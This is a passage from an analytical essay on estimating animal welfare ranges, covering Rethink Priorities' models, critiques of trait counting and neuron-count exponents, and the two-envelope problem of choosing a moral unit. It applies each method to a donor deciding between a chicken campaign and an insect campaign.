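
The technical report, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes how a computer turned these judgements into a welfare range:

1. It gives each trait a probability according to the reviewers' verdict. For "likely yes" it picks a number at random between 0.75 and 1, for "lean yes" between 0.5 and 0.75, for "lean no" between 0.25 and 0.5, and for "likely no" between 0 and 0.25. "Unknown" gets 0.
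2. It tosses a coin weighted by that probability to decide whether the animal has the trait this time.
3. It adds up the traits, counting those the team felt most sure about five times as heavily as the others.
4. It applies the formula of whichever model it is running. One model leaves the sum alone, one cubes it, and one divides the traits tied to pleasure and pain by the cognitive ones.
5. It divides the result by the score of a human, whom it assumes to have every trait.

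It repeats this 10,000 times for each species and model, which gives a spread of welfare ranges instead of a single figure.

An animal that can see a light flicker at faster rates than a person can may also experience more each second. Rethink Priorities put the chance that such differences in the rate of experience exist and matter morally at about 70%, and the chance that the flicker measure roughly tracks them at about 40%. It therefore gave the measure a weight of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If an animal can see flicker at twice the rate a person can, this adjustment raises its estimated welfare range by about 28%.

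The other adjustment is for sentience. Duffy started from probabilities that three colleagues had estimated in 2019, then compared the number of relevant traits each animal shows with the number that occur in unconscious human processes. If people can learn a simple association without being aware of it, then flies learning one is weak evidence that flies feel anything. To stop this comparison from moving the probabilities too far, she took the fourth root of the ratio between the two counts. She says that a square root or a sixth root would have been just as justified. A ratio of one half becomes 0.84 after a fourth root, 0.71 after a square root and 0.89 after a sixth root.

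The team also decided which models to leave out:

- The equality model gives every species the same range. Rethink Priorities feared that critics would accuse it of stacking the deck in the animals' favour.
- The quantitative model needed measurements that nobody had made for many of the species.
- A model that grouped the traits, and another based on just-noticeable differences, relied on assumptions that went beyond the project's own.

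The weight on the equality model, one of these choices, rose from zero in the 2023 estimates to 10% in Fischer's 2024 book. Duffy puts the probability that a black soldier fly is sentient at 0.294, so that 10% alone adds 0.1 × 0.294 = 0.029 to the fly's mean welfare range, more than twice its 2023 median of 0.013.

A trait marked "unknown" scores zero, while one marked "likely no" scores 0.125 on average. Oddly, this means an animal scores higher if scientists have tested it and found that it probably lacks the trait than if nobody has tested it. Rethink Priorities defends the zero as a way to avoid favouring animals, because it counts gaps in the literature as evidence against them. Critics worry that the scores may be too high, because the literature contains few negative results. Rethink Priorities accepts that this might justify cutting its figures by 25–50%, but not by 90%.

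### How far the authors trust it

Rethink Priorities calls its welfare range estimates placeholders, though the best available, and says that nobody should be very confident in estimates of this kind. It attaches credences only to much coarser claims. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it has a credence of 0.65 that humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of one another, which leaves a credence of 0.35 that the gap is wider for at least one of them.

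Rethink Priorities also has a credence of 0.7 that none of these vertebrates has more than twice the welfare range of another. This is hard to reconcile with its own table, where the pig's median is nine times the salmon's. The adjustment for sentience accounts for a factor of two (0.925 for pigs against 0.451 for salmon), and the team attributes the low scores for fish largely to a lack of research. The 0.451 is a makeshift figure, because none of the three colleagues had estimated a probability for salmon and Duffy started from the one for crabs. A reader suggested that this might be why bees came out above salmon. Rethink Priorities finds that result implausible but left it in place because it knew of no non-arbitrary way to correct it.

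The estimates have also changed. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the 2024 book uses the same basic method as before, and he stands by the headline claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours. But the book gives chickens a welfare range of 0.40 and black soldier flies 0.073, a ratio of 5.5, compared with 25.5 by the 2023 medians. The headline claim could still be true, but a donor who follows the estimates would now fund the insects instead of the chicken campaign.

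*Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin 2026) argues that effective altruists trust the project's figures far too much. Most of its objections concern the simple additive model, which has 60% of the weight in the book and counts how many of 48 traits an animal has. The count ignores degree, so shrimp and bonobos both score a point for being social, although bonobos probably have much more complex social lives. A list of 5,000 traits would probably put cleverer animals further ahead, because they have more narrow skills. It also isn't clear that some of the traits belong on the list. Anxiety, for example, might make an animal's worst moments more intense, or it might crowd out other feelings and leave the peak intensity unchanged.

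Brobin's last objection is the most damaging. Adding up traits assumes that each makes the same difference to the welfare range, but traits might multiply one another's effects. If every trait counts equally, an animal with 24 of the 48 traits has a range of 0.5. If the range grows with the cube of the count, as in one of the 2023 models, it is 0.125. If each trait makes the range 20% wider, it is 0.013, and if each trait doubles the range, it is about one seventeen-millionth. Even if the literature review establishes that the animal has 24 traits, it can't establish which of these rules is right.

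Fischer agreed with all these limitations. He replied that correcting them would move the figures in different directions, since filling gaps in the research would raise the figures for fish and flies, while scoring traits by degree would lower the figures for some animals. He also called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He wrote that they make sense to someone who already expects small differences if hedonism is true, and who puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming a large one.

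The figures depend both on the animals' traits and on a rule about what to assume when evidence is missing. The rule has some support, since people have often underestimated animals. But it is a convention about where to start, and someone who starts by assuming that a brain with a few thousand neurons probably feels very little can accept all the findings in the same literature review.

### How many feelings, or how strong?

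Buhler argues more specifically that most of the traits, and perhaps all, are evidence of how many levels of pleasure and pain an animal can tell apart, which he calls its acuity. The welfare range concerns how intense the strongest level is. He imagines, for example, a man called Loïc who can feel the slight unpleasantness of a room that is too warm and can feel excruciating agony, but nothing in between. Loïc has very low acuity but as wide a range as anyone. A sophisticated ant might be the reverse, able to feel many levels of mild discomfort but nothing worse.

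Acuity and range may still go together, depending on how evolution improves a simple mind. Buhler describes an ant with only two levels of pain. Mild hunger and the fear of drowning are both level 1, and starvation is level 2. One day the ant is a little hungry and sees a good leaf floating on a puddle. Because its hunger and its fear feel equally bad, it may well risk its life for the leaf. Two changes would help its descendants make a better choice:

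- Finer grading: the fear of drowning moves to a new level 1.5, and nothing feels worse than it did before.
- A wider range: starvation moves to a new level 3, which leaves level 2 free for the fear of drowning.

Both changes give the ant three levels and solve its problem, but only the second makes its worst experience worse. Evidence that an animal handles complicated trade-offs shows that evolution took one of these routes, but not which one. Buhler calls this the acuity problem, and he raises it equally against people who use such evidence to favour small animals and those who use it to favour large ones.

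Buhler considers three reasons for expecting acuity and range to grow together. One is that severe pain is wasteful in a simple animal. Suppose that feeling evolves separately in two creatures, Mildred and Dolores, who feel something only when they are about to starve. Mildred's pain is just bad enough to make her look for food, while Dolores's is much worse. Dolores might be so absorbed by hunger that she forgets to drink, or her pain might take more energy to produce. If so, evolution would keep simple animals' pains mild, and strong pain would evolve only in animals that can feel more levels of it. Buhler answers that imminent starvation ought to override everything else, that pain can be too weak as well as too strong, and that nobody knows whether intense feelings use more energy than subtle ones.

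The next reason is that the first feeling must have widened the range, since no range existed before it, so later changes probably widened it too. As Buhler says, this is weak, because finer grading was impossible until there was something to grade. The last reason is that someone who has no idea how often evolution widened the range and how often it made the grading finer should assume the two were equally common. Buhler rejects this use of the principle of indifference because the considerations on the two sides aren't symmetrical.

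His reply about Mildred and Dolores shows that the argument is inconclusive, but an inconclusive argument can still have some weight, which a defender of best estimates would want to count. Buhler's follow-up question is harder to answer. Even if acuity and range do go together, someone still has to say how range grows with acuity. If a chicken can tell apart 20 levels of feeling and an insect 2 (both numbers invented), and range is proportional to the number of levels, the ratio is 10 and the chicken campaign has the higher expected value. If range grows with the square root of the number of levels, the ratio is 3.2 and the insect campaign has the higher expected value. If each level is twice as intense as the one below, the ratio is over 260,000.

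Rethink Priorities draws a similar distinction when it argues that humans' mental abilities may give them a greater variety of feelings without making any of them more intense. This is part of its case for small differences between humans and other animals. But if mental sophistication isn't evidence that people feel more intensely than pigs, it is hard to see why it should be evidence that chickens feel more intensely than flies.

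What a donor should conclude from this depends on the starting assumption. Under Fischer's rule, weaker evidence for differences between species means smaller estimated differences, and with no such evidence, every sentient animal has the same welfare range. A donor who was sure that both animals were sentient would then value the chicken campaign at only 0.12 times the value of the insect campaign. Buhler considers this one of several possible responses, all with serious problems. He thinks the loss of evidence is a reason to be unsure whether the ratio is above or below 8.5.

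### Sampling the theories

Another way to get a number is to treat disagreement among experts as the measure of uncertainty. Bruns and Davies do this in *Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty*. Their simulation picks a theory of how much animals suffer and a theory of how much their suffering matters, multiplies the two results, and repeats this 10,000 times for six kinds of animal. They guessed how common each theory is from a general reading of the literature.

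| Theory | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Animals feel nothing | 3% |
| Animals feel less than humans, in proportion to some measure of their brains | 62% |
| Animals feel as much as humans | 30% |
| Animals may feel more than humans | 5% |
| Animal suffering doesn't matter morally | 10% |
| It matters less than equal human suffering | 30% |
| It matters as much | 60% |

The first four rows are about suffering and the last three are about its value, so each set adds up to 100%. For every animal except the elephant, 90% of the results fell between roughly 0 and 1, where 1 means the animal counts as much as a human.

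The averages are even less helpful. A cricket has a mean weight of 0.3, but its median is 100,000 times smaller, at 0.000003. The mean is so high because 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of the runs assume both equal suffering and equal value, which gives every animal a weight of exactly 1, whatever its brain is like. A chicken's mean is also 0.3, while its median is 0.002. A chicken therefore counts about as much as a cricket if we use the means, and the insect campaign is worth far more, but if we use the medians, a chicken counts about 670 times as much and the chicken campaign is worth 78 times the other.

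Bruns and Davies advise against using the mean, which is the average that expected value calls for. They also report a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean is zero if any result is zero, they replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁶. At least 12.7% of the runs give zero, because the animal feels nothing or doesn't matter, so replacing the zeros with 10⁻⁸ instead would have raised every geometric mean at least about tenfold.

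They present the paper as a demonstration of a method that others could later use with a proper survey of experts, and they say the results are very sensitive to the guessed shares. Browning, who reviewed it, wanted to know which papers they had read and how they had worked out each scholar's view. A survey would avoid that problem, and would remove the need to assume that a person's theory of suffering tells us nothing about their theory of value. But it would measure what experts believe, and if none of them has evidence about a cricket's worst pain, a survey of their opinions would not provide any.

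### Neurons and an exponent

Counting neurons at least starts from something that scientists can measure. Grilo, in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, uses the formula

welfare range = (the animal's neurons ÷ a human's neurons)ᵏ

where k is an exponent that says how fast the range shrinks as brains get smaller. If k is 0, every animal with neurons has the same range as a human, and if k is 1, the range is proportional to the number of neurons. If k is 2, half as many neurons means a quarter of the range.

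A human has about 86 billion neurons and a hen 221 million. Grilo uses 11,200 for farmed black soldier fly and mealworm larvae. A hen therefore has 0.00257 times as many neurons as a human, and a larva 0.00000013 times as many. The table gives the results for five exponents.

| Exponent k | Hen's range | Larva's range | Hen ÷ larva | Chicken campaign, if the insect campaign is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
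| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 0.051 | 6.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.00036 | 140 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 20,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 0.0000066 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 390 million | 46 million |

The larva's range shrinks by almost fourteen orders of magnitude between the first row and the last, although the neuron counts are the same throughout. Grilo's best guess for the exponent is 0.5, but in a comment on Brobin's post he accepted that reasonable best guesses run from 0 to 2. The two campaigns tie at an exponent of about 0.22.

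The row for 0.188 comes from the figures in Fischer's book. Grilo reports in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* that this exponent accounts for 78.6% of the variation in the book's estimates. The fit is a convenient summary of Fischer's figures, but it is no evidence about how strongly a hen or a larva feels, so it doesn't support the formula or the book. 30% of the book's weight is on a neurophysiological model that uses neuron counts, and the rest mostly reflects cognitive traits, which Brobin suggests animals may need more neurons to have. Grilo also accepts that many other bodily properties would fit about as well, because such properties tend to be correlated across species.

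Most specialists who have looked at the question doubt that neuron counts are a reliable way to compare welfare across species. Shriver, in a report for Rethink Priorities, found no good evidence or argument that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. Many neurons may serve only cognition, and neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* similarly concludes that brain size alone cannot measure the intensity of an emotion. It recommends that researchers stop adding markers into a score and instead ask narrower questions, such as whether a marker has been validated in the species being studied and what else could explain the behaviour.

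Even the neuron counts are uncertain. Duffy's figure for black soldier flies is about 344,000 neurons, thirty times Grilo's figure for larvae. Using Duffy's figure raises the exponent at which the tie occurs from 0.22 to 0.33. Dissection could settle the neuron count for any species and age, but nobody has described an observation that would favour one exponent over another.

The exponent also matters outside the two campaigns. Grilo estimates that soil nematodes, tiny worms with about 240 neurons each, together have 169 times as many neurons as all humans. He assumes that their average welfare is below neutral, by a quarter of the distance between neutral and a fully happy life. On that assumption, he finds that soil animals have more welfare at stake than all humans, farmed animals or larger wild animals if the exponent is 1.24 or lower, and that humans have the most if it is 1.25 or higher.

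### When there may be no answer

The difficulties described so far could all come from ignorance. There may be a true ratio between a chicken's welfare range and an insect's, as definite as the ratio between the masses of Grilo's two rocks. Michael St. Jules doubts this because words such as "conscious" and "suffering" may not be precise enough for every such question to have an answer.

Asked in a panel discussion whether chickens and octopuses are conscious, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said yes straight away. He hesitated before saying yes for bees, and explained that the issue was how minimal a bee's consciousness is and whether it deserves the name, rather than how confident he was. Someone could know everything about a bee's brain and still hesitate in the same way, just as someone who knows a person's exact height can hesitate over whether to call them tall.

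St. Jules builds this into a model. Philosophers have proposed many features as necessary for suffering, such as self-awareness, control over one's attention, or thoughts about one's own mental states, and each comes in degrees. A precise standard specifies which features a being needs, how developed they must be, and how to calculate its welfare. An animal then has one welfare range for each standard, and its range is zero under any standard it doesn't meet. Humans would have few zeros, and insects presumably many.

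Getting a single number from the list requires deciding how much each standard counts. St. Jules shows how little the evidence constrains the result. Suppose there are only two standards, and a person has a credence of 0.8 that the first is the right one and 0.2 that the second is. Chickens meet the first as fully as humans do and don't meet the second at all. If suffering on the second standard matters w times as much as suffering on the first, the chicken's expected range is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2w) of the human's. This equals 0.8 only if meeting either standard is equally important (w = 1).

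| Importance of the second standard (w) | Chicken's range, as a fraction of a human's |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99998 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 |

The person's credences are the same in every row, and so are the facts about chickens. A little doubt about the facts can limit how small a chicken's range gets relative to a human's. If there is a 1% chance that chickens meet the second standard, their range is at least about a hundredth of a human's, however large w is.

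If the two standards are rival theories of one underlying fact, w is not a free choice. A person's pain is then the same whichever theory is correct, and holding it fixed gives 0.8 (though one could hold the chicken's pain fixed instead, with a different result). Someone who thinks consciousness is either present or absent will probably see the standards this way. St. Jules's problem arises for people who think, as Dennett did, that animals can be "sort of" conscious. For them, once the features are known, there is nothing left to discover, and w depends on how much they decide to care.

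He thinks there are limits on which views are reasonable. He argues that adding neurons to a human brain would not make it any truer that the person can suffer, because people fix the meaning of "suffer" by reference to humans, as they fix the meaning of "water" by reference to H₂O. So standards that humans fail to meet probably deserve little weight, although he would give at least a 1% chance that some of them matter. It would also be strange if an animal's importance jumped up and down as its neuron count rose. But he concedes that a preference for simplicity may support these limits better than evidence does, and that the choices within them are highly arbitrary.

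St. Jules thinks we are in a worse position with welfare than Grilo's schoolchildren guessing at the law of gravity, because there may be no way to collect evidence about the weights and no fact about what they are. Averaging the plausible distributions, as Grilo would, can produce a decision, but if there is no such fact, the average doesn't estimate a true value.

The same model applies to the chicken–insect case. Suppose that chickens and insects meet an undemanding standard of suffering equally well, and that only chickens meet a demanding one. The chicken's range is then 8.5 times the insect's if the demanding standard has 7.5 times the weight of the undemanding one, where weight reflects both probability and importance. Experiments could in principle show beyond doubt that chickens meet both standards and the insects only one. A donor who accepted these results would still have to decide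 how much weight the demanding standard deserves, and should choose a different campaign if it deserves 5 times the weight of the other than if it deserves 10 times.

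## Which species' welfare serves as the unit

A donor who has settled every question about traits and standards might have precise credences, say one half in a ratio of 4 and one half in a ratio of 40. Expected value still doesn't pick out one campaign, because the result depends on which campaign's value is fixed. With the insect campaign fixed at 1, as in the calculations so far, the chicken campaign is worth 0.47 or 4.71, and the average favours chickens. But the donor could also fix the chicken campaign at 1. The insect campaign is then worth 8.5 ÷ 4 = 2.13 or 8.5 ÷ 40 = 0.21, and the average favours insects.

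| Campaign fixed at 1 | Other campaign if the ratio is 4 | Other campaign if the ratio is 40 | Average | Campaign favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 0.47 | 4.71 | 2.59 | Chickens |
| Chickens | 2.13 | 0.21 | 1.17 | Insects |

Under either hypothesis alone, the unit makes no difference, since 0.47 to 1 is the same comparison as 1 to 2.13. The two rows give different results only when the donor averages across the hypotheses. The average of 4 and 40 is 22, while the average of 1/4 and 1/40 is 0.1375, whose inverse is 7.3. For any uncertain positive ratio, the average is larger than the inverse of the average inverse. Here, 22 and 7.3 fall on opposite sides of the break-even ratio of 8.5.

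Using the insect campaign as the unit treats all the doubt as doubt about chickens. A ratio of 40 then means that chickens feel ten times as much as they would if the ratio were 4, so the higher ratio dominates the average. If the chicken campaign is the unit, all the doubt is about insects, and the lower ratio dominates because it implies that insects feel more. Switching from insect units to chicken units therefore cuts the influence of the higher ratio tenfold. A donor with equal credences who measures in chicken units makes the same choice as one who measures in insect units and has a credence of only one eleventh in a ratio of 40. The credence in a ratio of 40 needed to favour chickens is one eighth in insect units and 0.59 in chicken units.

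The choice of unit can change the result greatly. Grilo's neuron counts are 221 million for a hen and 11,200 for a fly larva. If welfare ranges scale with neuron count raised to an exponent, the two animals have equal ranges at an exponent of 0, and the hen's is about 390 million times the larva's at an exponent of 2. A donor with equal credence in those two exponents values the chicken campaign at about 23 million insect campaigns if insects are the unit, but values the insect campaign at 4.25 chicken campaigns if chickens are the unit.

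### Two envelopes

The puzzle resembles the two-envelope problem in decision theory. A person picks one of two sealed envelopes, knowing only that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much, so it should be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 times the one in hand. That looks like a reason to swap, but after swapping, the same reasoning would be a reason to swap back.

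In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Derek Shiller explains the error in the two-envelopes argument using amounts of $10 and $20. Someone holding the $10 gains $10 by swapping and someone holding the $20 loses $10, so the expected gain is zero. The argument's figure of 1.25 comes from using "the amount in my envelope" as a unit, although that amount is $10 in one case and $20 in the other. Spanos, in *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum*, also attributes the error to how the argument defines the two amounts as random variables.

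A donor who holds the value of the insect campaign fixed may be making the same mistake, because an insect's welfare range may differ between the two hypotheses. The person with the envelopes can redo the calculation in dollars, but a donor has no obvious equivalent unit. The envelopes are also interchangeable, so everyone can see that swapping is pointless even before anyone finds the error, whereas a donor comparing chickens and insects has no known answer to check a calculation against.

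### Two elephants and a human

Brian Tomasik applied the puzzle to animals in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering. You can spare either two elephants or one human from a temporary pain. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human (Tomasik notes that the estimate behind this is out of date), and you give equal credence to weighting animals by neurons and to counting every animal equally. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the two elephants is worth 0.5 on the first view and 2 on the second. The average is 1.25, so you should help the elephants. If helping the two elephants is worth 1 instead, helping the human is worth 2 on the first view and 0.5 on the second. The average is again 1.25, so you should help the human.

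Tomasik thinks the right response to this problem depends on whether the uncertainty is factual or moral. Suppose you have decided that pleasure is the number of neurons firing per second in certain parts of the brain. You have measured it in humans but not in elephants, and you think two elephants are equally likely to have half or twice as much as one human. If you set the human's pleasure at 1, it stays at 1 whatever you learn about elephants. It is therefore correct to average in human units, and the two elephants have the higher expected pleasure, at 1.25. The result is the same if you start by choosing the elephants, because switching to the human would lose 0.25 on average.

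Now suppose you know everything about both brains but are unsure how much neurons should matter morally. Each of your two moral views has its own scale, and multiplying every number on one scale by 1,000 doesn't change what that view recommends. If you do this to the view that weights by neurons, helping the human has an average value of 500.5 and helping the elephants 251. If you do it to the other view instead, helping the elephants has a much higher average value than helping the human. No fact about either view determines the right multiplier.

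Tomasik concludes that nobody should average over moral weights when the doubt about them is moral. If you are unsure whether a chicken counts two thirds or a tenth as much as a human, the average of 0.38 depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. He does not object to averaging over factual doubt about sentience. Much of the dispute since then has therefore been about whether doubt over welfare ranges is moral or factual.

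### Human welfare as the unit

Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues that most of the doubt about moral weights is factual and that human welfare should be the unit. His reason is that people value their own experiences directly. If scientists found that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, or that pleasure works through a different chemical than expected, a burn would still hurt just as much. Theories of suffering try to explain that familiar experience and to determine how much of it occurs in other animals, so the human side of the comparison stays fixed while the theories vary.

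One argument against using a chicken's welfare as the unit is that people understand it only by comparison with their own. Another is that it might be zero. Holden Karnofsky raised this problem in 2018 with the example of a donor who thinks there is a 50% chance that chickens count 1% as much as humans and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. In human units, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. In chicken units, a human is worth either 100 chickens or infinitely many, so on average no number of chickens could outweigh one person.

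Measuring welfare in human units gives a single answer to the chicken–insect case, but only after the donor adds numbers that the two ratios do not contain. The table below shows three invented sets of these numbers, each given equal credence. Welfare ranges are fractions of the human range.

| What is in doubt | Chicken's range if the ratio is 4, then 40 | Insect's range if the ratio is 4, then 40 | Ratio of the averages | Chicken campaign, if the insect campaign is 1 |
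|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only insects | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.01 | 7.3 | 0.86 |
| Only chickens | 0.08, 0.8 | 0.02, 0.02 | 22 | 2.59 |
| Both | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.01 | 10 | 1.18 |

The insect campaign has the higher expected value only if an insect's range under the lower ratio is more than seven times its range under the higher one. Shiller illustrates the general point with two charities. Suppose you thought a tuberculosis charity did five times as much good per dollar as a charity that removes lead, and you then learn that it does ten times as much. You still have to decide whether to think better of the tuberculosis charity or worse of the lead charity. The published estimates already contain such decisions, since the ratio of 7.4 between Duffy's means for chickens and black soldier flies is a ratio of two averages on the human scale.

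Using human welfare as the unit also tends to favour animals over people, as St. Jules acknowledges, because theories on which animals feel a great deal add far more to the average than theories on which they feel almost nothing. One reader worried that a small probability would then be enough to give insects, or even single cells, an overwhelming claim. St. Jules agreed, but attributed the problem to maximising expected value, and would give more weight to moral views that limit betting on unlikely outcomes.

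### The alien's calculation

One objection is that members of another species could use the same reasoning to favor humans. A reader of Shiller's post imagines a human and an alien who each see a friend of their own species drifting off into space, when only one friend can be saved. Both think that moral worth is proportional to neurons. Each has a credence of one quarter that the other species has a tenth as many neurons as their own, one half that it has the same number, and one quarter that it has ten times as many. The human therefore expects an alien to have 3.025 times as many neurons as a human and wants to save the alien. The alien makes the same calculation and wants to save the human. The reader thinks this reasoning must be wrong for chickens too.

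Shiller and St. Jules both accept the disagreement. Each party knows its own experience firsthand and lacks the other's evidence, so they may reach different conclusions. St. Jules suggests that they could agree to a trade, and adds that chickens are not making their own estimates of what humans are worth.

Someone who finds out how much a burn hurts has also learned something about whether it probably hurts another species more or less. Similarly, someone who opens an envelope and finds $100 should not always go on thinking that the other is equally likely to hold $50 or $200, because that depends on which amounts seemed likely beforehand. Another reader complained that nobody who uses human units ever makes this adjustment. Shiller replies that only peculiar starting assumptions, such as ones that favoured the other species from the outset, would let the odds stay even whatever the person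 felt. That weakens the charge that human units lead people into predictable losses. It also suggests that a donor can't simply assume equal credences in 4 and 40 and then fix the human range, since having felt human pain might be a reason to change those credences.

### What the reply to Tomasik requires

Rethink Priorities' models give humans a welfare range of 1 on every theory and give 0 to a being with no welfare. In his reply to Tomasik, Shiller says that these two fixed points put all the models on one scale. He presents the reply as his own view after discussions with colleagues, and it rests on several assumptions.

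The argument for using human welfare as the unit assumes that people have reliable access to their own capacity for pleasure and pain, whichever theory turns out to be true. Shiller admits that this access is somewhat mysterious. Pricking a finger shows how bad a pricked finger feels, but a welfare range runs from the worst possible state to the best, and few people have experienced either. Even St. Jules doubts that there is a precise ratio between the intensities of pains he has felt himself. If one human pain might be either half or twice as bad as another, the two envelopes problem arises again within a single person. He proposes repeating the calculation with each human experience as the unit, then reconciling the results with a method that needs no common scale.

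The reply also assumes a single moral view, hedonism. Shiller says the project's models differ over how brains and behaviour indicate feeling, not over what matters. One model, on higher and lower pleasures, did have an explicitly moral rationale, but he says dropping it would change little. On this account, a model that counts neurons uses them as evidence of how strongly an animal feels, whereas Tomasik's two views differ over whether neurons matter in themselves.

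Finally, there has to be a fact about how strongly an animal feels, beyond the traits used as evidence for it. According to Shiller, Tomasik and Carl Shulman both think that "suffering" is partly a moral term, so even all the physical facts might not settle which states count as suffering. In that case, doubt about welfare ranges is partly moral. Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens, because he is fairly confident that insects lack the robust kind of state that underlies human consciousness. In a comparison of chickens with insects, the vagueness that St. Jules finds in the idea of sentience affects the insect side, which is the harder one to measure. A donor could accept the reply when comparing chickens with people and still have no single unit for comparing chickens with insects.

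One reader of St. Jules's post proposed combining the ratios with a geometric mean, which gives the same result in any unit. The geometric mean of 4 and 40 is 12.6, and that of their inverses is one divided by 12.6, so the chicken campaign comes out ahead by 1.49 to 1 either way. St. Jules replied that the result is no longer an expected value. Shiller thinks the method might work as a rule of thumb, but sees no right way to average the ratios without knowing what they are based on.

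### Views with no common scale

If the two ratios express separate moral views, the donor can look for a method that doesn't add their numbers together. Tomasik prefers a moral parliament, in which factions representing each view bargain over the money. With equal seats, the faction for a ratio of 40 would probably fund chickens and the faction for a ratio of 4 would fund insects. This avoids choosing a unit, but someone still has to allocate the seats. The budget would be split, much as in the joint campaign, which did not have the highest value under any weighting.

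Another method, the zero–one rule, gives the worst outcome on each view a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. In the elephant case, the worst outcome is that all three suffer and the best is that none does. Helping the elephants then scores two thirds on one view and one third on the other, and helping the human scores the reverse, so the two options tie. For chickens and insects, the result depends on which outcomes count as worst and best. If the worst is that neither campaign goes ahead and the best is that both do, the chicken campaign averages 0.57 and the insect campaign 0.43. If exactly one must go ahead, the worst outcome on each view is the weaker campaign and the best is the stronger one. Each campaign then scores 1 on one view and 0 on the other, so they tie.

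Tomasik rejects the rule as a general method. Under it, someone unsure whether to count only their own welfare or that of all animals on Earth would probably have to be selfish, because it is easier to move one's own life part of the way towards its best than to move every animal's life as far.

Shiller thinks that different moral views can share a scale if they value the same thing for the same reasons. Suppose one view values only pleasure and freedom from pain, while another values these just as much and also values human flourishing. An animal programme is worth 500 on both views. A health programme is worth 1 on the first and 1,000 on the second. If both views get equal credence, the health programme has the higher expected value, at 500.5 to 500. A view that values more things therefore gets more influence over the result, and Shiller is not sure that this is a mistake.

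Carr, who argued against imprecise credences, proposes in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* that the values themselves can be imprecise. The latitude of Chile, for example, is best given as a range, 17 to 56 degrees south, because no single figure is correct. Similarly, a moral view might assign an option a range of values, with no true value inside the range to be uncertain about. Carr's main aim is to accommodate views that rank options but don't specify how much better one is than another. But the method also covers precise views that can only be compared imprecisely, like a donor's two ratios. The donor keeps a set of possible exchange rates between the views and applies a decision rule to the set.

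If both views and the exchange rates between them are imprecise, the donor also has to know which values on one view go with which values on the other. In Carr's example, two views are equally probable, and each has two admissible ways of valuing options A and B. If the donor pairs them one way, A is worth 4.5 or 0 and B is worth 1 or 2, so either could be better. If the donor pairs them the other way, A is worth 2.5 or 2 and B is always worth 1.5, so A is better. It is hard to see what fact could make one pairing correct. Including every pairing avoids the choice, but it also discards cases in which one view clearly values an option more highly than the other does. Carr prefers to start from hypotheses about the particular options, stated in relation to one another, instead of from complete moral theories. A donor would then have to say directly how the value of the chicken campaign on one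 hypothesis compares with its value on the other.

### Caution in two units

The choice of unit can still decide which campaign a donor funds when the donor looks only at worst cases. The worst-case rule values each option by its lowest expected value in the credal set. Suppose that set includes every credence from 0 to 1 in a ratio of 40. In insect units, the chicken campaign is worth 0.47 and the insect campaign 1, so the donor funds insects. In chicken units, the insect campaign is worth 0.21 and the chicken campaign 1, so the donor funds chickens. In both cases the donor funds the campaign that serves as the unit, because fixing its value at 1 removes all doubt about that value.

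Hurwicz's rule, which gives weight α to the worst case and the rest to the best, is less erratic. It favours chickens in both units if α is between 0.59 and 0.875. Below that range, it favours chickens in insect units and insects in chicken units. Above it, the rule favours insects in insect units and chickens in chicken units. Its recommendation therefore depends on the unit for donors who are very cautious or hardly cautious.

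The maximality rule gives the same answer in every unit if the set of probability assignments includes, for each ratio the donor takes seriously, one that gives that ratio probability 1. Under any single ratio, changing the unit multiplies the value of both campaigns by the same number, so it can't change which is better. If each campaign is better under some ratios, the rule leaves them unranked in every unit. If one campaign is better under every ratio, it is also better under any average of them. With a narrower set, the answer can depend on the unit.

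| Admissible credences in a ratio of 40 | Insect campaign as the unit | Chicken campaign as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Unranked | Unranked |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | Unranked | Insects first |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Chickens first | Insects first |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | Chickens first | Unranked |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Chickens first | Chickens first |

In the third row, all the assignments in the set support the same campaign, but changing the unit reverses which one they support. The donor therefore gets two confident and opposite rankings from the same beliefs.

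The arithmetic behind the table fits in one line. Let s be the size of an insect's range on the higher ratio divided by its size on the lower one, so that s is 1 in insect units and 0.1 in chicken units. The chicken campaign is better when

(odds of a ratio of 40) × s > 1/7.

Only the product matters, so a low credence and a small s have the same effect. A donor who treats the exchange rate as imprecise, as Carr suggests, can include every value of s from 0.1 to 1 in the set and apply maximality. The verdict then no longer depends on the choice of unit. But the chicken campaign ranks first only if every admissible credence is above 0.59, and the insect campaign only if every one is below 0.125. At a single precise credence of 0.5, the two campaigns are unranked.

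## Whether imprecise beliefs lead to needless losses

When a donor's credal set leaves two options unranked, the maximality rule allows either one. Over several choices, this freedom can lead to needless losses, as it did for the charity that chose between hens and flies in March and again in June. Elga's argument from such losses is the best-known argument against imprecise credences, and people still use it in debates about giving. In July 2026, Grilo endorsed Elga's conclusion and said he was therefore not worried by one argument that relies on imprecise credences to conclude that nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any action to another.

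### Two bets on the same claim

The argument uses two bets on one claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

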